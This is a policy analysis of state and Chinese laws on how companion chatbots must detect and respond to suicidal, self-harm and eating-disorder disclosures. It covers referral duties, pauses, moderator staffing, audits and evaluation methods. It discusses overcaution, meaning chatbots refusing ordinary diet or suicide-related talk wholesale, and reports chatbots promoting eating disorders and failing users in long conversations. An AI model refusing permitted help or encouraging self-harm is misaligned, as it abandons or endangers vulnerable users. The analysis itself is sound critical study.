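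| Judd and colleagues | Clinicians and trainees | Names the risk, shows concern, suggests help and invites more talk |
| Belli and colleagues | A language model with a clinical rubric | Asks directly about suicide, guides the user to human care and keeps to an AI's limits |
| Vowels and colleagues | GPT-4o, compared with clinicians | Explores the danger and responds in proportion |

Pichowicz told Science in Poland that a chatbot should say, "I cannot help you—please seek professional help immediately." Goel and colleagues would class that reply as a refusal, and the clinicians in the study by Judd and colleagues would mark it down for not inviting further conversation. In the refusal test, Claude Opus 5 told a user, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," which invites further conversation but doesn't refer the user to professional help.

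Tan and colleagues scored the same replies from five systems against several policies defining a good response, and the scores changed with the policy. An operator could therefore choose a favourable standard and truthfully report a high score.

Clinicians disagree even when they share a definition. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate how concerning individual replies were, and two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41, where 1 is perfect. In *K-Bench*, pairs of clinicians chose the same level of suicide risk 65.7% of the time. Narrower questions improve agreement. With VERA-MH's chain of mostly yes-or-no items, agreement beyond chance reached 0.77. But people who agree on every item may still have different views about whether those are the right items.

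Researchers use language models as graders because paying clinicians to read tens of thousands of replies would be too expensive. Vowels and colleagues report that GPT-4o matched their clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. This comparison exaggerates GPT-4o's advantage, because a consensus removes individual slips and is therefore easier to match than one clinician's judgment.

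There is also some evidence that language models grade generously. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, ChatGPT-4o rated 40 of 48 replies as more appropriate than expert suicidologists had. Its ratings still correlated with theirs at 0.93, so it ranked the replies in nearly the same order as they did. A detailed rubric may correct for this generosity, but such a grader's ranking of chatbots is safer to trust than its scores.

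### What simulated users can't show

Most of the conversation tests use software or a script to play the person in crisis. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 50 real voice conversations and found that the language overlapped substantially. But those conversations came from studies that excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison can't show that the software talks like a suicidal person.

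The clinicians working with Weilnhammer and colleagues judged 80% of simulated exchanges to be broadly plausible or genuine. This is some evidence that the exchanges are realistic, but Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians know therapy transcripts best, and that people tend to write to chatbots much more directly than they talk to therapists.

A simulated user also has no reason to hide a plan for fear of the police, and it can't call a helpline, so this kind of test can't show whether a reply leads anyone to get help. Belli and colleagues told their simulated users to leave if the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer, and many left in apparent frustration. Real users might leave sooner, or stay for hours because they have nobody else.

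Real posts avoid invented distress, but the people whose posts Goel and colleagues used were writing to strangers on social media rather than to a chatbot. Each post is also a single message, so nobody knows how its writer would have answered a chatbot's reply.

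## What must follow the first referral in Oregon, Washington and Colorado

California's and New York's laws barely address what should happen when a user gets a helpline number and keeps talking. Laws in Oregon, Washington and Colorado, which all take effect on January 1, 2027, go further, though only Oregon's sets a separate duty for that situation. Washington's law widens what an operator must detect, and Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules that would make operators explain and measure their response.

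### What the texts require

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to have a protocol that uses "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal or self-harm "ideation or intent". A user who expresses either must get a referral to 988 with contact information and a hyperlink. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may offer an accredited youth peer-support line instead. The protocol must also use "clinical best practices and expertise" to establish how the chatbot "provides additional intervention" for a user who continues to express such thoughts. Gluck points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the law doesn't define "additional intervention", so operators can't tell how active a role they must take.

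The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires only "reasonable methods" for identifying suicidal ideation or self-harm, expressly including eating disorders. The response can be "automated or human-mediated", and operators must take reasonable measures against content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm".

Colorado's HB 26-1263 requires a yearly report to the attorney general and a protocol for prompts about suicidal ideation or self-harm (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). The act also refers to "repeated or severe crisis indicators", which the attorney general's August draft rules define as signs that recur across a user's interactions or show heightened risk on an evidence-based measure (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational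 Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026).

| | Oregon | Washington | Colorado, with the August draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots covered** | Designed to simulate a relationship, with memory and unprompted emotional questions | Able to sustain a relationship | Public services that primarily simulate human conversation, with exemptions |
| **After the first referral** | Additional intervention based on clinical practice | No separate step | The operator describes how it handles risk that recurs or grows |
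| **Replies to prevent** | Encouragement | Encouragement and instructions | Anything that facilitates suicide or self-harm |

Oregon's law therefore does the most for someone who keeps talking, but it covers the fewest chatbots.

### One conversation, several messages

Suppose a nineteen-year-old student tells a companion chatbot, "I just want everything to be over by Friday." The chatbot asks whether they mean their exams or are thinking about suicide, and the student answers that some days they would rather not be alive. This answer expresses suicidal ideation, so the chatbot gives the 988 number and link.

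The student replies, "I know that number. I'm not calling." After revising chemistry with the chatbot for twenty minutes, they write, "Not that it matters, I won't be here for the results." A classifier given only this last message might score it as a remark about a holiday. Read with the earlier disclosure, it suggests continued suicidal thinking and possibly a move towards intent.

To apply Oregon's clause, the system needs a record of the referral, what the student said to prompt it, and how the student responded. Within one conversation, the text contains all of this, provided the classifier receives the full text. If the student opens a new conversation the next day, the operator must have stored this information. An Oregon operator could hardly argue that its product has no memory, because the law covers only companions that retain information from earlier sessions to personalise later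 ones. A jury would probably not look favourably on a companion that retained trivial details about the student but not the disclosure.

The law doesn't define what it means to "continue" either. The chemistry questions don't count because they don't express suicidal thoughts, but the remark about the results does count. The refusal to call is harder to classify because it doesn't mention suicide but answers a message that does. A cautious operator would treat it as part of the same disclosure and ask why the student doesn't want to call, which a counsellor would also want to know.

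Oregon's text also sets no time limit, so the operator has to decide whether a similar remark three weeks later continues the first one or starts again. Colorado's draft definition, which refers to signs that "recur throughout a user's interactions", suggests counting flags over a long period. The longer the period, the more false flags a system will count. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of an ordinary user's messages, with each error independent of the others. A user who sends 50 messages a week has about a 9% chance of receiving two or more false flags in one week and about a 60% chance over four weeks. A system that treated two flags as "repeated" and kept them indefinitely would eventually escalate nearly every heavy user.

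In practice, errors also cluster, because a novelist may write about the same suicide every night and be wrongly flagged each time. An operator could let old flags expire and count a remark only after the chatbot has asked what the user meant.

Under Colorado's August draft, minors' accounts would by default prevent the service from retaining information from earlier sessions. The draft makes an exception for data kept for the minimum period that a safety obligation requires, including "safeguarding a minor". An operator could therefore turn off the memory that personalises a teenager's chats but keep a short, separate safety record, similar to the notes OpenAI writes for rare high-risk situations.

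### When repeating the number isn't enough

The February 16 version of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) required a chatbot to keep responding with crisis-line details "until the user no longer expresses" suicidal or self-harm thoughts. It also required additional intervention. Ten days later, a House committee voted 8–0 to amend the bill (Nieubuurt, 2026, *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*). The enacted law does not require the chatbot to keep repeating crisis-line details, but it keeps the duty to provide additional intervention.

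A chatbot that answered the remark about exam results with only the same link would have met the requirement in the deleted sentence. It would probably breach the enacted text, because repeating the first referral isn't "additional" in any ordinary sense. Gemini 3.7 Flash's persistence in the refusal test by Nepal and colleagues comes close to the behaviour Oregon decided not to require.

Repeating the number isn't a violation in itself. The duty to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts isn't limited to the first time, so the safest reply would include the link again and add something new. Like a crisis counsellor, the chatbot could ask this student whether they intend to act before the results come out and who could be with them tonight.

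The clause mainly concerns how the operator designs its protocol. When one conversation goes wrong, the operator has a respectable defence if clinicians wrote and tested the follow-up, but a much weaker one if engineers simply set the banner to reappear. Outsiders can check some of this because operators must publish details of the protocol and a yearly count of referrals.

Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546*, a law firm's commentary, argues that this means companies must now "prevent or pay", and advises them to check who bears the cost of detection failures. Such advice could lead operators to have their chatbots refuse the whole subject, but those operators couldn't then easily claim to have provided further intervention.

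Oregon's law requires contact information and a link but doesn't require a human to intervene, so the user still has to contact the crisis line. Lines for Life, a crisis-line operator, championed the bill. Its press release, *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*, suggests a more direct connection to human care than the law requires.

In Washington, the chatbot could answer each of the student's remarks with the same script and still satisfy the referral clause. To object, the state would have to rely on the broader duty to maintain a protocol for "addressing" suicidal ideation, as New York would.

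### Eating disorders and ordinary diet questions

Washington had some reason to include eating disorders. A presentation by WaTech (2025), the state's technology agency, cited Common Sense Media safety tests in which chatbots promoted eating disorders. But people talk about food far more often than about suicide, and mostly for harmless reasons.

"How many calories should I eat to lose weight?" could come from a wedding guest, a runner, someone with diabetes or someone with anorexia. So could "Is it all right to skip breakfast?" The warning signs are more likely to be in a pattern than in any single question, such as when a person asks for a lower target every night or describes disgust after ordinary meals. A detector that checks each question separately must either miss many people with eating disorders or flag a great many people without them.

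The statute narrows the operators' task somewhat by requiring them to identify "expressions" of self-harm. A question about breakfast doesn't express an eating disorder, though "I ate dinner and now I hate myself" might. The law also defines self-harm as "intentional self-injury", which fits eating disorders awkwardly because many people who restrict food intend to lose weight and don't think of it as injury. A court would probably still apply the detection clause to eating disorders, since the clause specifically mentions them.

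The separate clause on content doesn't mention eating disorders, so it is less clear whether they also count there. If they do, a calorie target that is sensible for a runner could be an unlawful instruction for a person with anorexia. An output filter can usually recognize a suicide method from the reply alone, but it couldn't tell these two cases apart that way. It would need the conversation history, or the chatbot would have to ask.

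Two summaries of Washington's law make it sound stricter than it is. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, a law firm's guide, says the law prohibits companion chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Mondaq's *Washington’s New AI Companion Chatbot Law* suggests that operators also consider psychological or emotional harm. The enacted law does not ban discussing these subjects, and its definition of self-harm doesn't mention emotional harm. The original bill came closer to a ban because it required operators to prevent content "encouraging or describing self-harm". Legislators later added "how to commit" after "describing", which leaves room for content such as a memoir about recovery, and required only "reasonable measures" to prevent the prohibited content.

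The law's text allows the chatbot to answer the breakfast question with general nutrition advice. If earlier messages suggest a problem, the chatbot can leave out the numerical target and ask how the person has been feeling about eating. A developer who trusted the law firm's guide would instead train the model to refuse anything about food that sounded like dieting.

Washington requires referrals to "appropriate crisis resources, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line", but a suicide hotline would confuse most people who had mentioned only food. An operator could list a specialist eating-disorder service first and explain that the crisis text line also helps with problems other than suicide.

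### What Colorado's draft rules would measure

Colorado's attorney general chose to write rules about chatbots, though the state's act doesn't require him to. His *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that he did so partly because the act lets him add metrics to the annual report but doesn't describe them. His office filed a draft on August 11, issued an interim revision on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. By early December, it didn't appear to have published final rules, so the August terms on crisis protocols could still change.

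The August draft would require operators to describe their protocols in enough detail for the state to evaluate them. Its examples of what to report include the thresholds for human review, when an operator contacts emergency services, and how it distinguishes real risk from figurative language. They also include "model training or fine-tuning" and "refusal behavior", so a regulator could learn whether an operator had trained its model to withhold suicide methods or to avoid the subject altogether. But the examples don't require operators to adopt any of these practices, so an operator that never sends a conversation to a human reviewer could comply by disclosing that.

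The draft also improves on California's bare count of referrals. Operators would have to report their total number of conversations and the positive predictive value of their referrals, which is the share that followed genuine signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm risk. The two hypothetical operators that reported identical counts in California would report values of 60% and about 27%.

An operator could still report high accuracy while missing most of the conversations that need a referral. Suppose a third operator also had 2,000 conversations in which users expressed suicidal ideation or self-harm, but made only 200 referrals, 190 of them correct. It would report 95% accuracy, the best of the three, despite missing 1,810 conversations. The draft partly guards against this by requiring operators to describe how they find missed cases and to report the metrics they use to judge their protocols.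 But operators choose those metrics, so one that never estimates its sensitivity might have no sensitivity figure to report. The attorney general could ask for underlying records or a demonstration, which the operator would have to supply within 30 days.

The draft defines genuine signs as those identified by an evidence-based method that researchers have tested for sensitivity and specificity. Its examples include the Columbia scale and a single question about suicidal thoughts from the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Clinicians applying these to a transcript would still have to guess whenever the user hadn't said enough. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions would give them better evidence, which is a useful incentive to ask.

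The August draft also needs proofreading. It sets a deadline of July 1, 2027 for a report covering the whole of 2027.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reports that parents who had campaigned over the Colorado bill object to phrases such as "reasonable measures" and "technically feasible measures" because these give companies too much discretion. The Miami Herald described a bereaved mother's call for the governor to veto the bill. In October, parents asked for a stronger law alongside Phil Weiser, the attorney general whose office is writing the rules.

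Healthier Colorado (2026), which supported the bill, replied that "technically feasible" depends only on whether a system can do something, whatever the cost. The August draft partly reflects that view. To judge feasibility, the state would consider whether the operator could have substantially changed the chatbot or chosen not to release it. To judge "reasonable measures", it would consider whether the operator had tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios with minors, retested them after updates and fixed the failures.

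Those tests would make the standard harder to meet with a written policy alone. But they apply to Colorado's protections for minors against sexual content and emotional dependence. The parents' complaint is stronger in Washington, where the "reasonable" standard applies to crisis detection itself and the law doesn't list what an operator must test.

Business groups have the opposite worry. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions go beyond the statutes. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber notes that this offer isn't binding. The Chamber has a fair point about timing, since an operator can't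 build and validate a new measurement system in a few weeks. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups at the October hearing. EPIC, a privacy group, also testified there and joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* proposed that Washington give a legal defence to operators that disclose that the chatbot is AI, prevent it from claiming to be human, and adopt a protocol for referring suicidal users. The defence would reduce the pressure to refuse anything risky. It would also let an operator largely meet its duty with the first referral, however badly the rest of the conversation went.

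Companies have influenced these laws well before the rulemaking stage. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that Google helped write state bills and that technology companies have tried to exempt some of their key products. Sean Camacho, who sponsored Colorado's bill, told The Colorado Sun that legislators had worked with technology companies on a bill the companies could reasonably implement. Consulting the people who must build a safeguard is sensible, but letting them choose which products need it is much riskier, because the law wouldn't require an exempt chatbot to have a crisis protocol.

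Some of Colorado's exemptions depend on whether a service is "designed to simulate emotional companionship". Under the August draft, the state would consider whether the operator's training "prioritized, promoted, or failed to address sycophantic behavior". A company's training choices could therefore affect whether its assistant is covered.

### One setting for all three states

An operator could satisfy all three laws with one national setting. It would detect intent as well as ideation, cover eating disorders, give the 988 link and follow it with steps designed by clinicians. It would block both instructions and encouragement, and keep a safety record long enough to detect recurring signs. Under Colorado's draft, an operator could submit another state's report with an appendix supplying whatever was missing. Gluck expects operators to standardise how they meet other parts of these laws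 too, with some giving every user the hourly reminders that Washington requires for minors.

The setting that refuses soonest or shows the most helplines wouldn't do the most for someone at risk. Except where a law requires the chatbot to stop, the conversation has to continue for the further intervention in Oregon's clause to happen. Colorado's accuracy figure would reveal an operator that often sent helplines to people who weren't at risk, such as those who had only skipped breakfast.

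Oregon's damages create the opposite pressure, because they penalise missed referrals but not needless ones. An operator could manage both pressures by having the chatbot ask a question after an ambiguous remark and refer the user once they clearly express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. A question isn't a referral, so it wouldn't lower the reported accuracy. But the user might leave without answering, and a court might later decide that the first remark was clear enough to require a referral.

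A small company without clinicians might still prefer a filter that refuses all questions about suicide, self-harm and dieting in every state. Oregon's follow-up duty wouldn't prevent this if the company's product is a general assistant that falls outside Oregon's narrow definition. A runner in Texas could be refused an ordinary answer about calories because of a clause in Washington's law.

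## Rules that stop the chatbot and bring in a person

Oregon's follow-up duty implies that the chatbot keeps talking. In 2026 California's Assembly passed a bill that would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after a user's second sign of crisis until a person had read the conversation. China proposed that an employee take over the chat but later dropped the idea.

### How AB 1988 changed, and what became of it

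Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, in February 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows the original text, which she later deleted. It would have required the chatbot to answer a "credible crisis expression" with sympathy and the 988 number. If the user repeated or escalated the expression, the chatbot would have had to pause for 20 minutes, but no person would have had to read the conversation.

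On April 14 Pellerin replaced the timer with a person. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis written for a hearing two days later, sets out the new steps:

1. After the first credible crisis expression, the chatbot warns the user that it has detected one, encourages them to seek human support and displays 988's contact options. It adds that a second within 72 hours will suspend the conversation.
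2. After the second, the chatbot stops generating replies on any subject. The user sees a message explaining the pause, again with 988's details.
3. A human moderator reviews the expression in context, chooses a course of action under the operator's published policy and records the reasons. Only then can the pause end.

The moderator could lift the pause, suspend or cancel the account, or notify "appropriate contacts or authorities". The bill didn't favour any of these.

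Some summaries, including the digest printed with the bill, define a credible crisis expression as one that shows intent to harm oneself or others. The operative text is much broader because it covers "intent or desire". Someone who wants to hurt themselves but doesn't intend to would count. A passive wish to be dead might or might not count. The operator would have had to judge by context rather than by "keyword detection alone", so its classifier would have needed the surrounding conversation, and the system would have had to store a flag for three days.

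The bill went through the Assembly easily. Two committees approved it by 14–0 and 16–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026). Staff of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, recommended supporting it in the board's *Bill Analysis* (2026). The bill then stalled in the Senate, where Pellerin had three committee hearings cancelled in June. The last cancellation, on June 26, is the latest action GovBuddy lists. The legislative session and the governor's September 30 deadline for signing bills have since passed, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so AB 1988 appears to have died without a Senate vote.

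### The case for a pause

The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, argued that quick human help can give people in crisis the proper care that companion chatbots can't. According to the bill's findings, suicidal moments often involve rumination and a narrowed focus rather than a fixed intention, so interrupting the rumination should let the suicidal feeling subside, and the user can talk to a crisis counsellor during the break.

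That is plausible, but the supporters gave little evidence for it. The findings cite "crisis counseling research" on pauses without naming a study. Didi Hirsch's letter, as the committee quotes it, says human intervention can reduce risk "often within minutes" but doesn't identify the research behind this. Studies of crisis lines do report that callers feel less distressed afterwards, but those callers were talking to someone. AB 1988 required the moderator to read the conversation but not to contact the user, so a user who ignored the 988 link would have spent the pause alone.

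Adam Raine's case supports a different argument, that a pause stops a chatbot that is making things worse. His parents say ChatGPT's moderation system was flagging more than twenty of his messages a week by April 2025. If even a few of those flags had met the bill's definition, someone at OpenAI would have had to read his conversations. The committee's list of alleged harms also includes the death of a 26-year-old in Florida after he told ChatGPT that his preparations were complete and nobody alerted the authorities.

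Both cases support human review more strongly than they support stopping the chatbot. An operator could send a conversation to a reviewer while the chatbot keeps talking under stricter instructions. Pausing the chatbot helps only if the model can't be trusted for the next half hour. That was a reasonable fear about GPT-4o late in a long conversation, but it is less reasonable for a newer model that asks whether the user is safe and withholds information about self-harm methods.

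### Abandonment, delay and hidden distress

Suppose the student types "I just want everything to be over by Friday" on Wednesday night, and the classifier treats it as a credible crisis expression. The chatbot gives the warning and then asks, as a crisis counsellor would, whether the student is thinking about suicide. The student honestly says yes, which counts as a second credible crisis expression, so the chatbot stops replying.

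An operator could avoid this by training the model not to ask. It could also raise the classifier's threshold, because each pause would take staff time and probably annoy the user, whereas a banner has almost no such drawbacks. Either change would make the chatbot worse at finding people at risk. The bill's damages provision, taken from SB 243, would have discouraged both changes.

There is only indirect evidence that people feel abandoned when a chatbot stops answering. The people Tang and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether refusals help or hurt, and a refusal isn't the same as a pause of unknown length. The bill tried to soften the pause by forbidding operators to describe it as a punishment, but someone locked out for admitting to suicidal thoughts may well feel punished anyway.

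The April amendments made the delay worse by replacing a 20-minute pause with one that lasts until a moderator has finished. The bill set no deadline for the moderator, so the pause could last all night, and the chatbot could no longer tell the user when it would end.

Users would also have learned from the warning that one more such remark within 72 hours would stop the conversation and bring in a stranger. Anyone who wanted to avoid that could have used vaguer words, as some of LaForge and colleagues' interviewees did with crisis text lines. People could also have gone elsewhere or opened new accounts. The committee's analysis describes an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose account OpenAI had banned eight months before the killings. OpenAI later found that she had opened another one.

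Opponents raised other problems. The only one registered in April, a broadband trade group, wanted New York's narrower definition of a companion chatbot. In June CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected that the definition of a crisis expression could cover ordinary speech, that human review threatened users' privacy, and that the fixed steps and wording left no room for better methods. The complaint about wording is fair, because a required sentence saying that many people feel relieved after a short conversation with a trained counsellor does little for a user who fears the police. CCIA also saw a conflict with existing California law, but SB 243's referral duty isn't an obvious example, since the warning and the pause message both contained a referral.

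The bill's reporting rules were better than SB 243's. Operators would have had to report every credible crisis expression they detected, the length of every pause and the action that followed. The state could have seen how long people waited and how often moderators simply lifted the pause, a rough measure of false alarms.

### China's human takeover, and what replaced it

On December 27, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. If a user explicitly brought up carrying out suicide or self-harm, the provider would have had to have a person take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

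Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the takeover "striking and logistically complicated". It also cited the scholar Jeremy Daum, who pointed out that things could get worse if a stranger suddenly appeared in a conversation the user had thought was private.

Five agencies issued the final Measures on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The final text no longer requires a person to take over the conversation from the chatbot. The comparison below relies on the complete Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

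| | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs of serious distress or risk** | Prewritten replies that comfort the user, encourage them to seek help and offer professional support | Replies that comfort the user and encourage them to seek help, with no template required |
| **Suicide or self-harm** | A person takes over, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
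| **Who gives a contact when registering** | Minors and older people | All users |
| **After finding a major safety risk** | If the risk concerns a user, restrict or end that user's service | If the risk is in the service, restrict functions or stop providing it |

China's rules therefore still bring in a person, but that person is now usually a relative or friend rather than an employee. The change in the last row also matters, because the draft could have led a provider to cut off a suicidal user as a safety hazard, while the final text focuses on faults in the product.

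Article 13 requires providers to contact someone when a life-threatening situation, such as carrying out suicide or self-harm, has clearly appeared. A passive wish to be dead probably doesn't qualify, and the student's remark about Friday almost certainly doesn't. But the article doesn't require anyone to check the flag first, so a provider could apparently comply with an automatic text message. Even a very good detector can produce mostly false flags. The article also makes no exception for users who are afraid of their emergency contact. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, by contrast, is voluntary and includes human review.

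The Measures also regulate training directly, while the American state laws leave it to operators. Providers that pre-train or fine-tune models must make the output safer through methods such as negative sampling, which uses examples of what the model shouldn't produce, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad replies. Providers may not generate content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. "Hints at" is vague enough that a cautious developer might train the model to refuse. But the text doesn't forbid discussing suicide, and the duty to comfort a distressed user requires the chatbot to say something.

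Another article makes that training harder by requiring providers to get a user's separate consent before training on conversations that contain sensitive personal information. Real disclosures of suicidal thoughts would be the most useful examples for a classifier, but many users will presumably not agree to share them. Synthetic conversations are the obvious substitute, and the Measures require providers to assess the safety of those conversations.

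### How Chinese providers comply

The clearest changes so far are at registration. 钟 (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article from the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, describes trying several companion apps, including EVE and MoMood. Users who said they were adults had to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Collecting that phone number lets an app make the call that Article 13 requires, but it doesn't show whether the app detects a crisis or whom it wrongly reports. Yao Rong, an education professor quoted in the article, makes a similar point about pop-up reminders and modes for minors. He thinks regulators should also look at whether the platform takes effective measures once it finds a risk.

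Providers don't yet have detailed standards to follow. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), published the day the Measures took effect, quotes Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute as saying that supporting standards still needed work. Until they exist, each provider has to decide for itself when a threat to life has "clearly" appeared. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable users, and propose adding mental state. That might protect a suicidal adult better than a rule based on age, but the provider would have to infer and record users' mental condition.

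Outsiders can check very little of this. Any service at launch, and any with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, must assess how it identifies and responds to users in extreme states. Provincial regulators receive the reports, but the Measures don't require providers to publish them. The largest fine, for violations that harm someone's life or health, is 200,000 yuan (around $30,000), an amount New York's fines can reach in two days.

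### How many reviewers a pause would need

The number of reviewers depends on how many conversations the system pauses and how long each review takes:

moderators = (pauses per week × minutes per review) ÷ (60 × reviewing hours per moderator)

On a service with one million weekly users, the same hypothetical detector as before would flag 1,350 people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent and 9,985 who don't. AB 1988 required a review only after a second flag within 72 hours. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second reached that point, once each, the service would pause about 1,674 people a week, or 0.17% of its users. About 40% of the pauses would be correct, compared with 12% of the original flags, so waiting for a second flag would filter out many mistakes, though it would still pause the novelist.

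Suppose also that each moderator spends 25 hours a week reading conversations and the rest of their time on breaks, training and supervision.

| | Reviews per week | Minutes each | Total hours | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second flag only, quick review** | 1,674 | 5 | 140 | 6 |
| **Second flag only, careful review** | 1,674 | 15 | 419 | 17 |
| **Every flagged user** | 11,335 | 15 | 2,834 | 114 |

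A reviewer might need only five minutes to recognise that a user is writing a novel, but fifteen is more realistic for reading several days of messages, making a decision and writing down the reasons. All these figures would be higher under the bill's actual definition, because more people express a desire to harm themselves than show planning or intent.

A staff of 17 moderators could keep up only if pauses arrived at a steady rate. In practice, pauses would bunch together and people would wait. About ten would arrive each hour, and one moderator can finish four in that time, so two on duty would keep falling behind. With three on duty, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 20 minutes before a review starts. A fourth cuts that to about three minutes. Keeping three moderators on duty around the clock requires 21 employees, and keeping four requires 27. These waits are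 calculated for constant demand day and night, so they would be longer at busy times.

A service with 100 million weekly users would need roughly 1,700 moderators for the reading alone, which a company of that size could probably afford. Staffing would be harder for a small operator. With 10,000 weekly users, it would pause about 17 people a week but need seven employees to keep one moderator on duty at all hours. It would be tempted to let pauses run until morning, which the bill allowed. It could also hire a contractor that reviews for several companies, because the bill let an operator's "agent" do the review.

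### What moderators would need

AB 1988 defined a moderator only as a natural person who works for the operator or acts on its behalf, and it required no training. This is a serious gap because the moderator could decide whether to contact a user's family or the police. Moderators would need to distinguish a wish to be dead from an intention to act, and to recognise fiction, slang and dark jokes in every language the service supports. They would also need separate training on threats to other people, which the bill handled through the same process.

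Moderators would do better if they could write to the user and ask what a remark meant. The bill didn't prevent this, though it barred operators from giving the user a diagnosis or risk assessment during a pause. Asking would make the review similar to the human takeover that China abandoned. Daum's objection would apply again, but it would be weaker because the user would have been warned that a person might read the conversation. A moderator who can alert the authorities should also have a clinical supervisor available, as crisis line staff do when they consider sending emergency services.

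Moderators' hours would need limits too. A moderator who spent 25 hours a week on reviews, at 15 minutes each, would read 100 of these conversations, about 40 of them from people planning or intending suicide. Some shifts would be at night, and a tired moderator who has just cleared several users who were writing fiction may clear the next user too quickly. A second person could recheck a sample of lifted pauses to catch such errors.

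CCIA's concern about privacy is well founded. In this example, a stranger would have read the conversations of 1,674 people each week, and around 1,000 of those people would have shown no sign of planning or intent. The bill barred identifying details from the annual report to the state, but it didn't limit how much of a conversation the moderator could read or how long the operator could keep the moderator's notes. China's Measures are stricter, requiring encryption and access controls and generally barring providers from passing conversations to third parties without the user's explicit consent.

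An operator could add its own limits by hiding the user's name, logging each time a moderator opens a conversation and deleting the notes after a fixed period. It could also show the moderator only the two flagged remarks at first and reveal more if they were unclear. But the moderator would nearly always have to read the rest to understand a remark like the one about Friday.

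## Adam's Law on parental alerts, release assessments and audits

AB 1988 stalled, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed another California bill from the same session, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose mother testified in support, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. The law covers what operators do when a child is in immediate danger, how they test chatbots before release, and who audits the results. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) call it the only US law that requires child-safety risk assessments and independent audits of companion chatbots.

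Most of the duties start on July 1, 2027, and apply only to operators that allow users under 18. A company that excludes them must still determine its users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, is therefore only slightly wrong to report that Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, negotiated its way out of the bill.

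### Alert a parent or connect the child

An operator that admits children must have a documented crisis protocol with timely support inside the service and a clear referral to a crisis service. A further duty begins when the operator "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. It must then do at least one of two things:

- If the child's account is linked to a parent's, notify the parent as soon as practicable and tell the child about the alert. This option isn't available if the alert would risk serious harm to the child.
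- Give the child streamlined access to 988 or an equivalent helpline, for example by connecting them directly through their own device.

The clause requires "at least one" of its options, so an operator could comply by giving every child in danger a button that calls 988, without alerting a parent. Eichen and Leong also read the clause as a choice, although some news reports wrongly describe the parental alert as the only option.

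Earlier drafts gave operators less choice. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version required operators to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of any "covered harm". That term included financial harm and invasions of privacy as well as physical injury. Because most flags would be false, that version would probably have alarmed many parents whose children were safe.

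The enacted text leaves the operator to determine whether a threat exists and doesn't specify how. A company could rely on a classifier's score or have trained reviewers check each case, as OpenAI does before alerting parents. The wording also gives operators an incentive to use weak detectors, because an operator that finds fewer threats has to act less often.

The law doesn't define "imminent" either. Suppose a sixteen-year-old writes on Wednesday, "I just want everything to be over by Friday," and, when the chatbot asks, says they have a suicide plan for Friday. Under 988's guide, risk is imminent when someone is very close to acting, while Crisis Text Line asks about the next 24 to 48 hours. A cautious operator would use Crisis Text Line's longer period, at least for showing the 988 button, since an unnecessary button does the teenager little harm.

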